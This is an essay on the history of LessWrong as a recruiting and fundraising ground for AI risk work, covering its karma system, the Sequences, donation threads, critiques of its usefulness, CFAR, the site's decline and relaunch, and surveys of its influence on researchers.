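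The threshold also changed how people voted. Kaj Sotala, one of the first commenters, wrote that he had been upvoting fairly loosely but became much more careful once votes decided who could post. He had also noticed himself upvoting a bland comment because others had already done so.

Users also asked whether a post had to be about rationality itself or could apply it to a particular subject. Yudkowsky thought applications were dangerous for the moment, but he was willing to let votes decide and reminded users that "you are the market". He said they should demand more enlightenment from a post the further it strayed from the topic, and he warned them against upvoting a weak argument because they liked its conclusion.

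Later rules raised the stakes for new authors. According to LessWrong's old About page, a vote on a comment was worth one point, but a vote on a main post was worth ten. An author who had just reached 20 points and whose first post ended at −3 would therefore finish with

$$20 - 3 \times 10 = -10$$

points, and could no longer post. One user said that first attempts often ended between −2 and −5, even when the author might have become a good contributor, and feared that such people would not come back. He wanted a higher threshold, so that new authors would have more points to lose.

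Readers also voted down posts by established authors. On 2 December 2009 Roko posted *11 core rationalist skills*, which has 72 points. Fourteen minutes later he posted *Help Roko become a better rationalist!*, which has −7. The institute wanted people who were keen to improve, but a newcomer who saw that score might have concluded that asking for help was unwise.

Users could cast downvotes only up to four times their own karma, so people who never commented could not downvote. This gave them a small reason to comment. Readers who preferred not to comment could follow the promoted posts, which the About page calls "a filtered stream for the casual/busy reader". Donors with little spare time could keep up with the site this way, and potential researchers could read and argue about everything.

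### The reading list

The About page directed people who wanted to read systematically to the Sequences. In *Misc Meta*, an Overcoming Bias post from late 2007, Yudkowsky counted 40,965 words in his November posts, excluding comments. Two years at that rate would come to about 980,000 words, or 65 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. He doubted that he could sustain the pace, so the real total may be lower, but a newcomer still faced weeks of evening reading.

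The length of the Sequences may have been useful to an institute looking for exceptional researchers, because anyone who finished had shown patience and interest. But a possible donor might have given up long before reaching the essays on AI. The posts were also hard to navigate. As late as September 2011, a user proposed ending each post with a link to the next one in its sequence, which he thought would make the Sequences more addictive and attract more readers. He offered to add the links himself if somebody gave him editing rights.

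The wiki page *Less Wrong/2009 Articles/Summaries*, written by PeerInfinity, Unnamed, Wellthisisaninconvenience and other users, summarized each of the year's posts in a few sentences. A newcomer could use the summaries to choose what to read. Writing them also gave useful work to people who did not want to publish an essay and have strangers vote on it.

A much later article, Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, attributes the cults partly to an implicit promise in the Sequences. Readers could supposedly learn an art of thinking that would make them brilliant and successful and place them in a small elite shaping humanity's future. The article calls this untrue. Such a promise would have helped recruitment, but Yudkowsky did not state it as a purpose, and in 2009 he was complaining that self-described rationalists got little personal benefit from their craft.

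### Instructions for building a group

That complaint comes from *The Craft and the Community*, a sequence of essays Yudkowsky had saved as starting material for the new site. In his guide of the same name, he describes the essays as a list of tasks and warnings for anyone who later tried to build such a group, and admits that they are not a complete recipe.

Several of the essays are about joining groups. In *Your Price For Joining*, Yudkowsky compared this to the Ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People who refuse to join a group until it changes to suit them are also setting a price. He thought nonconformists set it far too high, like fifty people who each insist on 20% of the money, ten times what there is in total. His rule was that people should not refuse to contribute because of a fault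 unless they think it is worth fixing themselves, however much effort that takes. *Tolerate Tolerance* adds that members should not shun a colleague merely for being polite about cranks.

He also asked what would keep people involved. He wrote that someone who needed help after a tidal wave would do better to ask the Pope to mobilise Catholics than to ask Dawkins to mobilise atheists. He suggested that this might be less because Catholics fear Hell than because they regularly meet in person with others who share their cause. He thought rationalists could organise around a useful task and deliberately design the kind of community that churches provide as a by-product of worship.

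In *Money: The Unit of Caring*, Yudkowsky argued that members should donate money rather than a few hours of unskilled help, though many people prefer to give time. Unskilled help wastes the advantages of specialisation, he reasoned, so they should work at what they do best and use the proceeds to pay other specialists. In a companion essay, he advised people to get their good feelings separately, by helping somebody in person, and to choose their main donation by calculation alone.

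In other essays, Yudkowsky warned about what could go wrong inside the group. A martial arts school can teach useless techniques for decades if its students never have a real fight and so have to trust the teacher. He saw the same danger for a school of rationality. He thought that psychotherapy had split into rival schools because a therapist could gain more prestige by founding one than by curing patients. He therefore suggested that students should at some point leave and test their skills in the outside world instead of hoping to become teachers. By his own account, readers did not like that essay. He also considered nine possible reasons why so few women joined such communities, which left fewer potential recruits for every cause.

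Yudkowsky offered this advice to any cause, and nearly all of it would have suited an atheist society as well as it suited the institute, which needed people willing to join an imperfect organisation and give it money. The advice rests mostly on analogy and his own experience. Near the end of April, he complained in *Less Meta* that the series had pushed users towards conversation about conversation, and that grand plans had made present achievements look small. In the last essay, he left others to work out how to fight procrastination, coordinate groups and test students. According to Asterisk, he stayed out of the community-building projects that followed.

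### Voting as a defence

Yudkowsky gave his fullest defence of voting in *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism*, published on 21 April 2009. He described an online community as a garden of intelligent discussion. In his example, a fool joins and the older members feel obliged to correct him, so he soon dominates the conversation. The most invested members stay, but the community attracts fewer good newcomers. When a second fool starts talking to the first, the people with the highest standards leave, since they have the best alternatives.

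His historical example was Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. New students arrived every September and gradually learned its manners, until commercial access brought a constant flood of newcomers. He thought people from universities underestimated the danger because their own discussions are protected by high fees and entrance requirements. A website has no such barriers, and anyone who stops enjoying it can leave.

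Yudkowsky had once thought that communities failed to defend themselves out of naivety, but he now blamed an egalitarian instinct to stop any leader from gaining too much power. He thought this instinct made members treat a moderator who removed bad comments as if he were seizing power. He said he had seen rationalist communities die because they trusted their moderators too little. LessWrong had given much of the moderator's job to its users, so he told them to trust themselves. He bet that when they wanted to downvote a comment but worried that they merely disagreed with it, the comment really was bad at least nine times out of ten.

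This is the clearest case of Yudkowsky himself connecting a feature with recruitment, though he meant recruitment to the site, not to the institute. He had no data to support the nine-in-ten figure. LessWrong also may not yet have had the problem he described. In an early discussion of the karma code, wmoore, who worked on the software, wrote that he had seen no truly obnoxious users. Advice to downvote without hesitation probably improved the average comment, but newcomers who had not yet learned the site's habits were likely to lose the most from it.

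Yudkowsky later proposed to remove every comment by a user he considered a troll. He said he would rather have let readers vote the comments down, but that they weren't vigilant enough. Another user asked him not to remove them, because dealing with a troll was good practice.

### From comments to a fellowship

Some readers met in person at meetups. Yudkowsky was already planning one in the San Francisco Bay Area for January 2008, while he wrote for Overcoming Bias. A notice on LessWrong (2009) announced one in Philadelphia for 16 December. By August 2011 the institute claimed to have local chapters in London, New York, Paris, Los Angeles, San Francisco, Washington and more than twenty other places.

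In late 2009, the institute invited people to become more involved by applying to be Visiting Fellows. The fellows ranged from undergraduates to people with doctorates, and they came for two or three months to work on the foundations of AI and related questions. The short stay made joining a smaller commitment. It presumably also helped the institute judge applicants, since it had no reliable test of rationality but could read their posts and then watch them work.

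On 5 March 2009, the day LessWrong opened posting to users, Sotala commented on how karma affected his own voting. He was a Visiting Fellow from April to July 2010. That December he posted one of the institute's fundraising appeals on LessWrong, disclosed his fellowship, and urged readers to give so that the institute could publish more papers.

The order of events doesn't prove that the site recruited Sotala. Many early users had read about the institute on Overcoming Bias, and he could have applied without commenting on LessWrong. But the site let him take part long before he had to travel. Muehlhauser went further, rising from intern to executive director.

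### Raising money from readers

The appeal that Sotala posted, *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010), began with text by the institute's Michael Anissimov. Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans would match donations up to a total of $125,000 until 20 January 2011. Anissimov addressed readers interested in "optimal philanthropy", which he defined as getting the most expected benefit for humanity from each dollar. This was close to the marginal reasoning that Yudkowsky had said his audience needed to learn.

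During the early appeal, donors had kept quiet while critics wrote to the mailing lists, but this time people announced their gifts. A user called Rain gave $2,700, his entire bank balance, and later another $850. Somebody else sent a cheque for $13,200. A third person said he was reporting his 500 euros to encourage others, and one reader signed off with "Donated 1,000 units of caring", a reference to Yudkowsky's essay on money.

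Other users rewarded these donation announcements with karma. One user noticed that his $100 donation had earned more points than another user's £300, and attributed the difference to the joke he had made with it. He calculated that the £300 donor had paid $32 a point. A user who had given $13,200 then said that, at that rate, he was still owed more than 400 upvotes. Another user congratulated the institute on making money from LessWrong by selling karma.

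Rain's gift started an argument about whether it is sensible to empty one's account. He explained that he had other savings, a secure job and relatives who would help him. The others therefore considered an imaginary John, who has only a reliable job and an overdraft. One of them gave John a 3% chance of losing his job within a year. He valued the donation at 27 units of benefit, the resulting hardship at −300, and another year of saving at 1. The expected values were

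$$\text{donate: } 0.97 \times 27 - 0.03 \times 300 = 17.19 \qquad \text{save: } 0.97 \times 1 + 0.03 \times 0 = 0.97$$

On these figures, John should donate unless the hardship would do more than about thirty times as much harm as the gift would do good. His opponent thought eviction and ruined credit would be far worse than that for most people, and recommended building an emergency fund first and giving more later. Somebody else remarked that either side could win by choosing suitable numbers, so the method readers had learned did not determine how much they should give.

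Early in the campaign, one donor estimated that gifts mentioned in the thread came to about $6,700, when the official total was $8,500. If the estimate was right, users of the site had given most of the money so far, although some of them might have given anyway. Social pressure was probably one reason they gave. When a user asked whether a small donation made sense if people ought to give everything to the best charity, he received at least one downvote, and another reader said the question made him uncomfortable.

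### LessWrong "as a resource"

In its *Strategic Plan* (2011), the Singularity Institute committed to cultivating LessWrong and the wider rationality community "as a resource for Singularity Institute" to help mobilise people and other resources. It planned to recruit supporters through the site, use it for collaborative problem-solving, publish posts to keep it active, and produce materials to make meetups more enjoyable and productive. It said it needed more critical thinkers "for use in recruiting, project implementation, and fundraising".

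In 2009 Yudkowsky had openly hoped to recruit a fraction of LessWrong's users. By 2011 the description of the other users had changed. In the essay on many causes, a student who left to campaign for drug reform counted as a success of the shared project. In the plan, the institute valued the community as "a critical source of funding and talent" and did not say what it would owe to members who chose another cause. The institute hoped to work more closely with humanists and people interested in effective charity, but the reason it gave was that they tended to share its goals.

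The plan also shows that, two and a half years after LessWrong opened, the institute was looking for mathematicians mainly elsewhere. It proposed visiting universities, mathematics olympiads and programming contests to find researchers, and listed LessWrong separately as a place to recruit supporters. The division was not strict, because the institute credited the site with progress on decision theory and hoped for more. It also expected Yudkowsky's planned books on rationality to reach "the technical researchers we need".

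None of the readers who replied to *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), the announcement on LessWrong, objected to the phrase "as a resource". One had given $500 in January and had not intended to give again so soon, but the plan persuaded him to send $500 more. Others welcomed the proposal to move rationality training to a separate organisation. One of them pointed out that most people who learn to reason better will never do anything connected with AI. He also feared that linking rationality to the Singularity would make rationality less respectable without helping the Singularity.

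One user in the thread made a small attempt to recruit another. When she said she was not competent to work on problems in decision theory, he told her it was "Time to level-up then" and explained that he was trying to encourage people towards this work. She was preparing for a career in neuroscience.

### Points for talk and points for work

A month after the plan appeared, Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2011), raised a weakness in the karma system in *How to incentivize people doing useful stuff on Less Wrong*. He wished the site could give karma to the programmers who improved it. He also wanted someone to summarise research on how a machine could learn people's preferences, which would help with Yudkowsky's proposal for a Friendly AI's goals, but he was very sceptical that anyone would do it. He suggested that users pledge their own karma to such tasks until the reward was large enough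 to tempt someone.

In the replies, one user recalled that a witty remark could earn twenty karma, giving the example of answering "I'm not!" to a post that called LessWrong's users contrarian. In the early days, that joke alone would have earned its author the right to post. A literature review might take weeks and attract fewer votes, because fewer people could judge it. Another user thought the task was too big for a volunteer and recommended dividing it into smaller assignments.

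Muehlhauser's readers disagreed about whether this needed new software. Raemon said people who did something useful for the site usually posted about it and received karma for the post. That works for a visible new feature, but another user noted that most programming changes would bore nearly everybody.

The most popular reply opposed a suggestion to link the site to Facebook, for fear of an "Eternal September", the endless flood of newcomers that had ruined Usenet. A user who disagreed said he had introduced many friends to LessWrong by sharing articles on Facebook, and that the site had no advertising or other obvious way to reach people like them.

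## Where did the site drift from its recruiting purpose?

By 2011 a joke on LessWrong could earn more karma than weeks of useful work. Some users had feared since the site's first spring that it would become a place where clever people talked about rationality for fun. A decade later, others complained that discussion of AI had crowded out discussion of rationality. Either change could have made it harder to recruit people to work on AI risk. People who enjoy talking may never do more than talk, and a site that is mostly about AI may put off readers who come to learn how to think.

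### Alexander's doubts about the benefits

On 9 April 2009, five weeks after readers began posting, Scott Alexander published *Extreme Rationality: It's Not That Great*. He used "extreme rationality" to mean what the techniques of Overcoming Bias and LessWrong add to the good sense of an intelligent person who knows some science. He said the techniques had cleared up his own thinking, but he doubted that they brought anyone money, status, popularity or scientific discoveries.

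Another user, Vladimir Nesov, had asked people to list the benefits of rationality in their lives. Only a handful answered, and most of their answers were not very practical. Anna Salamon, who gave one of the few impressive lists, was surprised by the weak response, since placebo effects and coincidence alone should have produced some success stories. Alexander also looked at the followers of Alfred Korzybski, who had taught an earlier system of clear thinking called General Semantics, and did not find an unusual number of geniuses among them.

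He thought the main obstacle was akrasia, the failure to do what one has decided is best. In a chemical reaction, the ingredient that runs out first limits the product, and adding more of the others makes no difference. If people are short of willpower, more rationality will not help them much. He also thought that most people already reason well about their own business and save their wild ideas for politics and religion. He guessed that the correlation between studying these techniques and succeeding in life was about 0.1, or perhaps 0.2 in fields like finance. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for:

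$$0.1^2 = 0.01 \qquad 0.2^2 = 0.04$$

On his guess, then, differences in training would account for between 1% and 4% of the differences in success.

Alexander proposed that readers test this by counting their conscious decisions. They would note when the special techniques had at least a one-in-three chance of changing the result, and whether they then did what they had decided. He had tried this for a few days and found that he almost never used the techniques, though he admitted that the experiment was badly controlled.

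Yudkowsky replied that the techniques came out of his own work on AI, and that he hoped others would extend them to their own problems and report what they learned. He conceded that somebody might use his "Crisis of Faith", a method for seriously reconsidering a cherished belief, only once a year. Alexander answered that Yudkowsky was a poor test case, because his job was to understand and build a rational mind. After someone mentioned evidence-based medicine, Alexander agreed that he had set too high a standard for what counted as extreme rationality. He predicted that good classes in statistics and biases could improve performance in some fields by 10–20%, with most of the gain in the first year.

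This hurt the recruiting plan less than it hurt the hope of self-improvement. Alexander still expected deeper study to help people think about religion, politics and philosophy, and to give to charity more efficiently. The institute needed people to reason well about such matters. A doctor could still follow the argument for Friendly AI and donate, even if the essays had not made them better at medicine. Readers who had come to get ahead in their careers were the most likely to leave disappointed.

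Readers took Alexander's criticism well, and only one post from that month now has a higher score. Yudkowsky also accepted part of it. In *Go Forth and Create the Art!*, Yudkowsky (2009) wrote that there was "more absent than present" in his art of rationality. He hoped the essays would at least give people who set out to improve human thinking a "saving throw" (a gamer's term for a last chance to avoid harm) against inventing a new religion instead.

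One commenter thought he expected too much of his readers, who were mostly programmers looking for something to read when they should be working, and warned that LessWrong could become "rationalist-porn for daydreamers". Another said it largely was already, but would be worth having even if only 5% of it had any effect.

### Friedman's "shiny distraction"

Patri Friedman, a co-founder of the Seasteading Institute, made the harshest version of this complaint. In *Self-Improvement or Shiny Distraction* (2010), he argued that LessWrong probably harmed people who really wanted to become more rational.

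Friedman defined "Work" as time in which people direct their attention to the tasks they have judged most effective for their goals, a skill they improve only by practising it. He argued that a blog's short, entertaining posts draw attention away from those tasks, so a person who reads one to overcome procrastination is practising the wrong habit. Worse, in his view, many readers felt that their time on LessWrong already counted as self-improvement, which made them less likely to try anything harder. He did not object to *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction, on these grounds, because people knew they were reading it for fun.

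Friedman supported the argument with research on expertise showing that deliberate practice takes effort, is not enjoyable in itself, and often follows exercises chosen by a teacher. He therefore wanted local groups with paid instructors. He recommended learning from CrossFit, a fitness movement, and from "pickup artists", men who train in attracting women, because both made their members practise. Everyone who had told him they got useful practice from the LessWrong community said it came from local meetups.

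Several commenters replied that they read the site in their free time, or to learn about biases and existential risk. Friedman accepted in a note that reading it was probably good for them. He thought understanding existential risk was important for anyone deciding how to help the world, although helping the world was a minor part of most people's goals.

That concession largely removes the threat to recruitment. Friedman was describing a poor place to train, but a site that entertains people while showing them important ideas may still recruit very well, and the short, enjoyable posts he disliked gave readers a reason to return. His criticism applies more to future researchers than to donors. A donor has to act only occasionally, whereas someone who reads about rationality every evening instead of studying mathematics may never learn enough to do the research.

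### Yudkowsky's list of mistakes

In his February 2015 preface to *Rationality*, the book that collects the Sequences, Yudkowsky listed five mistakes he had made, from largest to smallest. The largest was failing to see that the hard part of learning to think well is working out how to practise. The second was writing to help people with "big, difficult, important problems", using abstract examples, when he should have helped them in daily life. The other three were writing too much about belief and too little about action, organising the essays badly, and being too ready to call stupid ideas stupid.

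The two largest mistakes resemble what Friedman had said, and they mainly hurt the teaching. Someone recruiting people to work on a big, difficult problem has good reason to write about such problems, and abstract examples may have attracted readers who enjoy them. The lack of practice was more serious for future researchers, who would have to use the techniques as well as understand them.

Bad organisation probably did drive away some recruits, who gave up before they reached the essays on AI. The rudeness may have driven away others. In 2009 Yudkowsky wondered whether it was useful to have people around who openly despised homeopathy, since ridicule can make believers reconsider. By 2015 he worried more about building communities that treat unpopular outside views with contempt. The institute's own view of AI was unpopular in 2009, and academics who found the tone offensive had little reason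 to consider it. Yudkowsky thought his readers had been good about not bullying people and gave Alexander some of the credit.

He still believed that the essays had helped "a surprising number of people a surprising amount", though not reliably.

### Did Yudkowsky choose the material to persuade?

Other critics suspected that the essays taught a selective version of rationality that led readers towards the institute's conclusions about AI. Yudkowsky had partly admitted that AI influenced his choice of topics. In *Go Forth and Create the Art!*, he said that he had written so much about "cognitive reductionism", the explanation of thinking in terms of simpler parts, because of his own projects. This does not show that he chose evidence to mislead readers about AI.

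One user objected to the psychology in the essays. He said much of the research on mental shortcuts and biases was less trustworthy than parapsychology, and that people on the site accepted it because they already wanted to believe almost everyone was irrational. He preferred the work of Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist who criticized that research. In one study he liked, people's overconfidence disappeared when they estimated how often they were right instead of giving a probability for each answer. Another user replied that readers who reject "ideological" results might misjudge which results are ideological, which could leave them less accurate than if they had trusted everything. The first user agreed, and said people should distrust their own motives too.

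If he was right about the psychology, this matters for the argument about AI, because someone who already believes that experts reason badly can more easily believe that most AI researchers have overlooked a deadly danger. But the argument does not depend on that belief, since researchers can overlook a danger for ordinary reasons, such as being busy with something else.

In July 2015 the blogger Topher Hallquist accused LessWrong of being "against scientific rationality" and wrote that attacking the mainstream version of it had always been the whole point of the Sequences. A commenter in the thread *LessWrong against scientific rationality* on r/SneerClub, a forum that mocks the site, argued that the belief that an AI could rapidly become all-powerful depends on it being able to work out physics without running experiments, so Yudkowsky needed readers to think that pure reasoning could replace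 experiments.

Alexander replied within a week in *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality* (Slate Star Codex, 2015). He said that Hallquist claimed to be writing about a community but mostly listed beliefs of Yudkowsky's that he thought false or overconfident. Alexander granted that this focus on Yudkowsky was partly fair, because Yudkowsky had founded the community and still had great influence there, but he compared it to criticising Planned Parenthood today because Margaret Sanger believed in eugenics.

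Alexander's comparison is a better defense of the community than of the essays, which LessWrong still recommends to newcomers. The essays have a stronger defense in the preface Yudkowsky wrote five months before Hallquist's article. He called the experimental method the most famous part of the way of thinking he wanted to teach, and praised scientists for giving up theories that experiments do not support. He added that this way of thinking also applies outside the laboratory. A reader can reasonably object to how far outside it he went, but Hallquist's phrase "entire point" is too strong.

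A LessWrong user made a more specific criticism in 2022. He thought the Sequences were noble and very well written but "tragically flawed", because they relied on assumptions about the brain that had become less plausible. In his account, AI researchers in 2007 disagreed about whether the brain was efficient and whether people could understand how it worked. Anyone who thought it was inefficient and hard to understand had little reason to study neuroscience and would prefer formal mathematics. He put Yudkowsky in that camp, and thought the success of deep learning, which trains large networks loosely modelled on the brain, was evidence against its view. He also said that the Sequences taught readers to change their minds when new evidence arrives, so a reader who learned that lesson could reject some of what the essays had implied about AI.

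### The Center for Applied Rationality

The institute responded to the lack of practice by giving the training to a separate organisation, as it had proposed in its August 2011 plan. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), called the Center for Modern Rationality for a time, became separate in late 2012.

The separation made sense because reading had not given people enough practice, and an institute for AI research was poorly placed to provide the staff, rooms and teaching exercises that workshops need. A separate organisation could also teach people who had no interest in AI. Salamon, whose essay *Humans Are Not Automatically Strategic* had prompted Friedman's, co-founded CFAR. Yudkowsky wrote in his preface that CFAR was working on repairing his largest mistake.

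CFAR also took some of the energy that might have gone into writing. Yudkowsky had spent months on a new book about rationality, but readers found the drafts unexciting. He suspected that his enthusiasm had gone into the first 63 chapters of the Harry Potter story, which he was writing in his time off. He and his colleagues asked Alexander to try retelling the material, but Alexander was about to start a new job and his first attempt did not quickly solve the problem. Yudkowsky then decided that the story and CFAR had together already achieved much of what he had wanted from the book.

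LessWrong kept the essays and the discussion. It no longer had to turn readers into skilled reasoners by itself, but it needed a reason for people to keep writing there. The new arrangement did not solve the teaching problem. Alexander later reported in Slate Star Codex's *The Craft And The Codex* that rationalists widely felt they had made the least progress on the art of rationality itself. Meanwhile, AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, had become a scientific field. Effective altruism, a movement to do the most good with charity and careers, had become large and rich. CFAR was still active at the end of 2025, when Salamon posted on LessWrong to announce new workshops and ask for donations.

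### Decline and relaunch

LessWrong became much quieter after its best-known authors turned to other things. The EA Forum dates this to around 2013, when Yudkowsky began to focus on fan fiction and Alexander started his own blog. The change was gradual, since Friedman had mentioned Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story three years earlier. By June 2014, users were discussing a post with charts of the decline, and in 2015 and 2016 the site had only a fraction of its former activity.

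In April 2009 Yudkowsky wrote that every community he had tried to build had decayed as soon as he paid it less attention, and he hoped that karma would prevent this on LessWrong. Karma could not replace two popular authors, because it could only sort the posts that people wrote.

The decline hurt LessWrong more as a place to talk than as an introduction to the institute's ideas. The old essays stayed online, and the book came out in the middle of the quiet years. Some readers followed Alexander to his blog, where he went on writing about rationality. But someone who finished the essays in 2016 would have found few people to discuss them with, and discussion had been one of the ways the site turned readers into colleagues.

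The managers who took over in 2017 gave AI a more definite place the next year, when they opened the AI Alignment Forum for technical research. Everything posted there also appears on LessWrong. Lightcone Infrastructure says that most measures of activity on LessWrong have grown between three and nine times since 2018. Those figures include the Alignment Forum, so they do not show how much discussion of rationality recovered.

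### The growth of AI posts

A member of LessWrong's team reported in *So, geez there’s a lot of AI content these days* (2022) that none of the site's six core topics had accounted for more than 30% of posts in 2021. The topics were AI, rationality, "world modeling", "world optimization", community and practical advice. From April 2022, posts about AI increased sharply while posts on the other topics stayed roughly constant, and the front page was often almost entirely about AI.

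The team member thought two very pessimistic posts by Yudkowsky had contributed to the increase. Google's language model PaLM and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 came out about the same time, and many people began to take the danger seriously and write down their thoughts. Projects that recruited alignment researchers, such as SERI MATS and Refine, were also producing people who worked on the problem full time.

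A rising share does not necessarily mean that people wrote less about rationality. Suppose that a site publishes 30 posts about AI and 70 others each month. If the others stay at 70, the number of AI posts *A* that would raise the share to 60% is

$$\frac{A}{A+70} = 0.6 \quad\Rightarrow\quad A = 105$$

The site would then have three and a half times as many posts about AI and the same number about everything else. But the front page has limited space, so visitors would see fewer posts on other topics unless they looked for them.

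The team worried that people who could contribute on other topics might see only posts about AI and leave. They also believed that good work on AI needed rationality in particular, because it involves philosophical and political questions that people tend to reason about badly. They commissioned an online version of CFAR's handbook as an "emergency injection of rationality". Because the full Sequences collection has about 400 posts, they also made a selection that a newcomer could read in a weekend. In January 2023, they began promoting posts on rationality and world modeling in the list of latest posts.

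Some readers asked why the team did not move AI content to the Alignment Forum. A team member answered that the forum was for especially good work that researchers could show to colleagues, while most of the discussion happened on LessWrong. AI had also motivated much of the site's interest in rationality, through the question of how to build a perfectly rational mind from scratch.

Readers reacted very differently to the AI posts. One had been there since the beginning and came almost entirely for AI. Another read almost none of the posts because there were too many, and authors so rarely cited earlier work that it was hard to tell which posts were new. A rural reader with no technical training found the pessimism so distressing that they had hidden the topic and were close to blocking the site. When someone suggested that they could probably contribute to the field, they replied that this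 would mean risking their family's livelihood. A software engineer with three children also doubted that anyone would match his salary while he started a new career.

No moderator seems to have published a comparable share for 2025 or 2026, and small samples vary too much to substitute for one. Of eight consecutive posts from 10 and 11 September 2025, at least four were about AI. Of eight consecutive posts from 30 December, none had a title about AI and three were about CFAR. Readers still upvoted posts on other subjects. A post by someone who had eaten bear fat with honey and salt flakes has 324 points, the same as *The Problem*, a long 2025 post arguing that AI could destroy humanity.

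The managers' priorities are clearer than the numbers. In a December 2025 fundraising appeal on GreaterWrong, Oliver Habryka said people should view much of Lightcone's work that year as an attempt to help humanity respond to transformative AI. LessWrong had almost twice as many visitors as in previous years. New content had more than tripled, but much of it broke the site's rules on AI-written text, and moderation had become the team's main work apart from programming. Habryka said language models were sending hundreds to thousands of people a day to LessWrong as one of the best places to talk about AI. The models were also helping to produce the bad submissions his team had to remove.

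### Fulfilment or reversal of the 2009 plan

Yudkowsky had turned to rationality so that more people could eventually understand and join the work on AI. A site full of people discussing that work looks like the result he wanted. Lightcone Infrastructure claims that, especially before 2022, the vast majority of public thinking about existential risk from AI took place on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Its staff also estimate that in 2017 a newcomer needed more than 200 hours to learn enough from public material to contribute to alignment research, if it was possible at all, and that by 2020, 20 to 30 hours with the best posts was enough to get many people started. Lightcone made both claims while asking for money, but a faster introduction to the problem is useful to future researchers.

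The change could be called a reversal of what Yudkowsky said he wanted for the site. He had meant Friendly AI to be only one of several causes there, but by late 2022 AI often filled the front page. The original plan was for people to come for rationality and hear about AI later, but many now come for AI, and the moderators try to interest them in rationality.

The present site probably serves the 2009 plan's purpose of finding researchers well, because people who want to work on AI can find the problem and one another at once. It is less suited to the plan's method of winning over people who do not yet care about AI, like the atheists and drug reformers Yudkowsky once hoped to teach.

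How much the loss matters depends on how much the work on AI needs the essays on reasoning. LessWrong's team thinks it needs them a great deal, and regards a culture of rationality as the community's main advantage in alignment research. The team member who described the 2022 surge knew a prominent AI researcher who disagreed.

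## How many people did LessWrong bring to AI risk work?

Nobody kept a count of the people who came to AI risk work through LessWrong. The evidence is a few surveys, some lists of names, and people's own accounts of how they got involved. The answer differs depending on whether one counts researchers, donors, or readers who took the danger seriously but neither worked on it nor funded that work.

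### Researchers up to 2014

In November 2011 Muehlhauser, who had just become the Singularity Institute's executive director, invited LessWrong's users to send him questions. In the thread, Carl Shulman, who worked for the institute, wrote that Yudkowsky had spent several years mainly on Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and a book, partly to recruit a larger team for Friendly AI (FAI) research. Wei Dai, a cryptographer and regular user of the site, replied that this effort apparently had not produced "even a single full-time FAI researcher". He granted that a few people were almost certainly doing more and better research than they would have without the Sequences. He asked whether the institute had expected this result, and whether the effect was starting to snowball or the blogs had already done what they could.

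Shulman did not dispute the figure of zero. He said that more and more talented people in mathematics and computer science were showing interest, and that some had started PhDs in AI. But the institute had hardly any core team or research programme for them to join, and Yudkowsky did not plan to return to AI full time until he had finished the book. The institute was therefore partly to blame for the figure.

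Shulman thought that with plenty of money he could put together a fairly competent team from people he already knew. He was less sure about attracting a large share of the world's best scientists. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project had 21 people who had won or would later win a Nobel Prize.

Part-time recruits were easier to find. Dai said that LessWrong's discussions of decision theory had made significant progress and had created a group of people strongly interested in the subject, some of whom became the institute's research associates. Another user thought the results were still tenuous and had mostly made the problem clearer.

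Dai suggested doing the same with strategy, because some readers might become useful strategists if the institute explained its plans on LessWrong. Muehlhauser expected to learn more from an hour with the researcher Paul Christiano and an hour with Bostrom than from four hours of writing for casual readers, and he feared that readers without enough background would think he sounded crazy. Salamon had given similar reasons before, but she now said they had been excuses and that she had really wanted to avoid alienating people. In 2011, the institute's leaders did not yet treat LessWrong's users as potential colleagues, at least on strategy.

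Dai also doubted that more researchers would necessarily help. He worried that a merely competent team might prove a design safe, then discover that the proof was wrong or that it had proved the wrong thing. This happens often in cryptography, even after decades of practice. Shulman replied that he would give more weight to people's motives and reasoning ability than to scientific talent, because the team had to be willing to abandon a design it could not show to be safe. If Shulman was right, LessWrong was a sensible place to look for such people because it was about changing one's mind, even if very few people came from it.

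By the spring of 2014 the institute had three full-time Friendly AI researchers, about 25 former workshop participants who had done well and wanted to return, and about 40 promising applicants, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014). At that year's Effective Altruism Summit, Yudkowsky said there were only four full-time Friendly AI researchers in the world: himself, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein at MIRI, and Stuart Armstrong at the Future of Humanity Institute. A LessWrong user found this hard to believe and asked Muehlhauser, who said Christiano might count as half a researcher, since he spent part of his time at Berkeley on related mathematics.

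LessWrong cannot have recruited Yudkowsky, who founded it. Armstrong worked at the Oxford institute whose name appeared on both blogs, so he could have learned about AI risk through his job. That leaves Soares and Fallenstein as the most likely recruits. The user who reported the count speculated that all four might be LessWrong users and fans of the Harry Potter story, and considered asking them, but being a user doesn't show that LessWrong brought someone to AI risk work.

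Two people is a small number for a site with more than a thousand active readers, but it would have been half of the world's full-time researchers by Yudkowsky's strict definition. That definition excluded people who studied the strategy of AI risk or worked on safety as part of an academic job.

### Later surveys of people in the field

Larger surveys began in 2020, when Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, asked people what had led them to their work. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes the 217 respondents as mostly involved or interested in "longtermist" work, which aims to improve humanity's long-run future and includes AI safety. The organisers invited only people whose careers they expected to do a lot of good.

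Respondents first thought of anything that had increased their likely positive impact and picked the four most important factors. They then rated 34 named organisations, authors and meeting places. For one of its measures, Open Philanthropy gave 1 point for "slightly helped", 3 for "helped" and 10 for "helped a lot", and subtracted the same amounts for the corresponding kinds of hindrance. Someone who ticked both "slightly hindered" and "helped" therefore contributed

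$$\frac{-1 + 3}{2} = 1$$

point. Yudkowsky's works were among the influences that did well on nearly every measure. LessWrong was in a second group, with the Center for Applied Rationality and OpenAI, whose results depended more on how the organisers asked the question.

The questionnaire asked people to credit LessWrong separately from the Sequences and Yudkowsky's other writing. That makes sense for a grant-maker deciding whether to support the website, but the essays were central to the 2009 plan, so judging that plan means considering both results together.

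The answers were also somewhat unstable. Rose closely examined a sample of 50 people. After seeing the list, about a fifth of them named one of their biggest influences as something they had earlier left out, even though they had chosen something else from the same list at that point. Seeing a familiar name may remind people of a real influence, or they may pick something they like.

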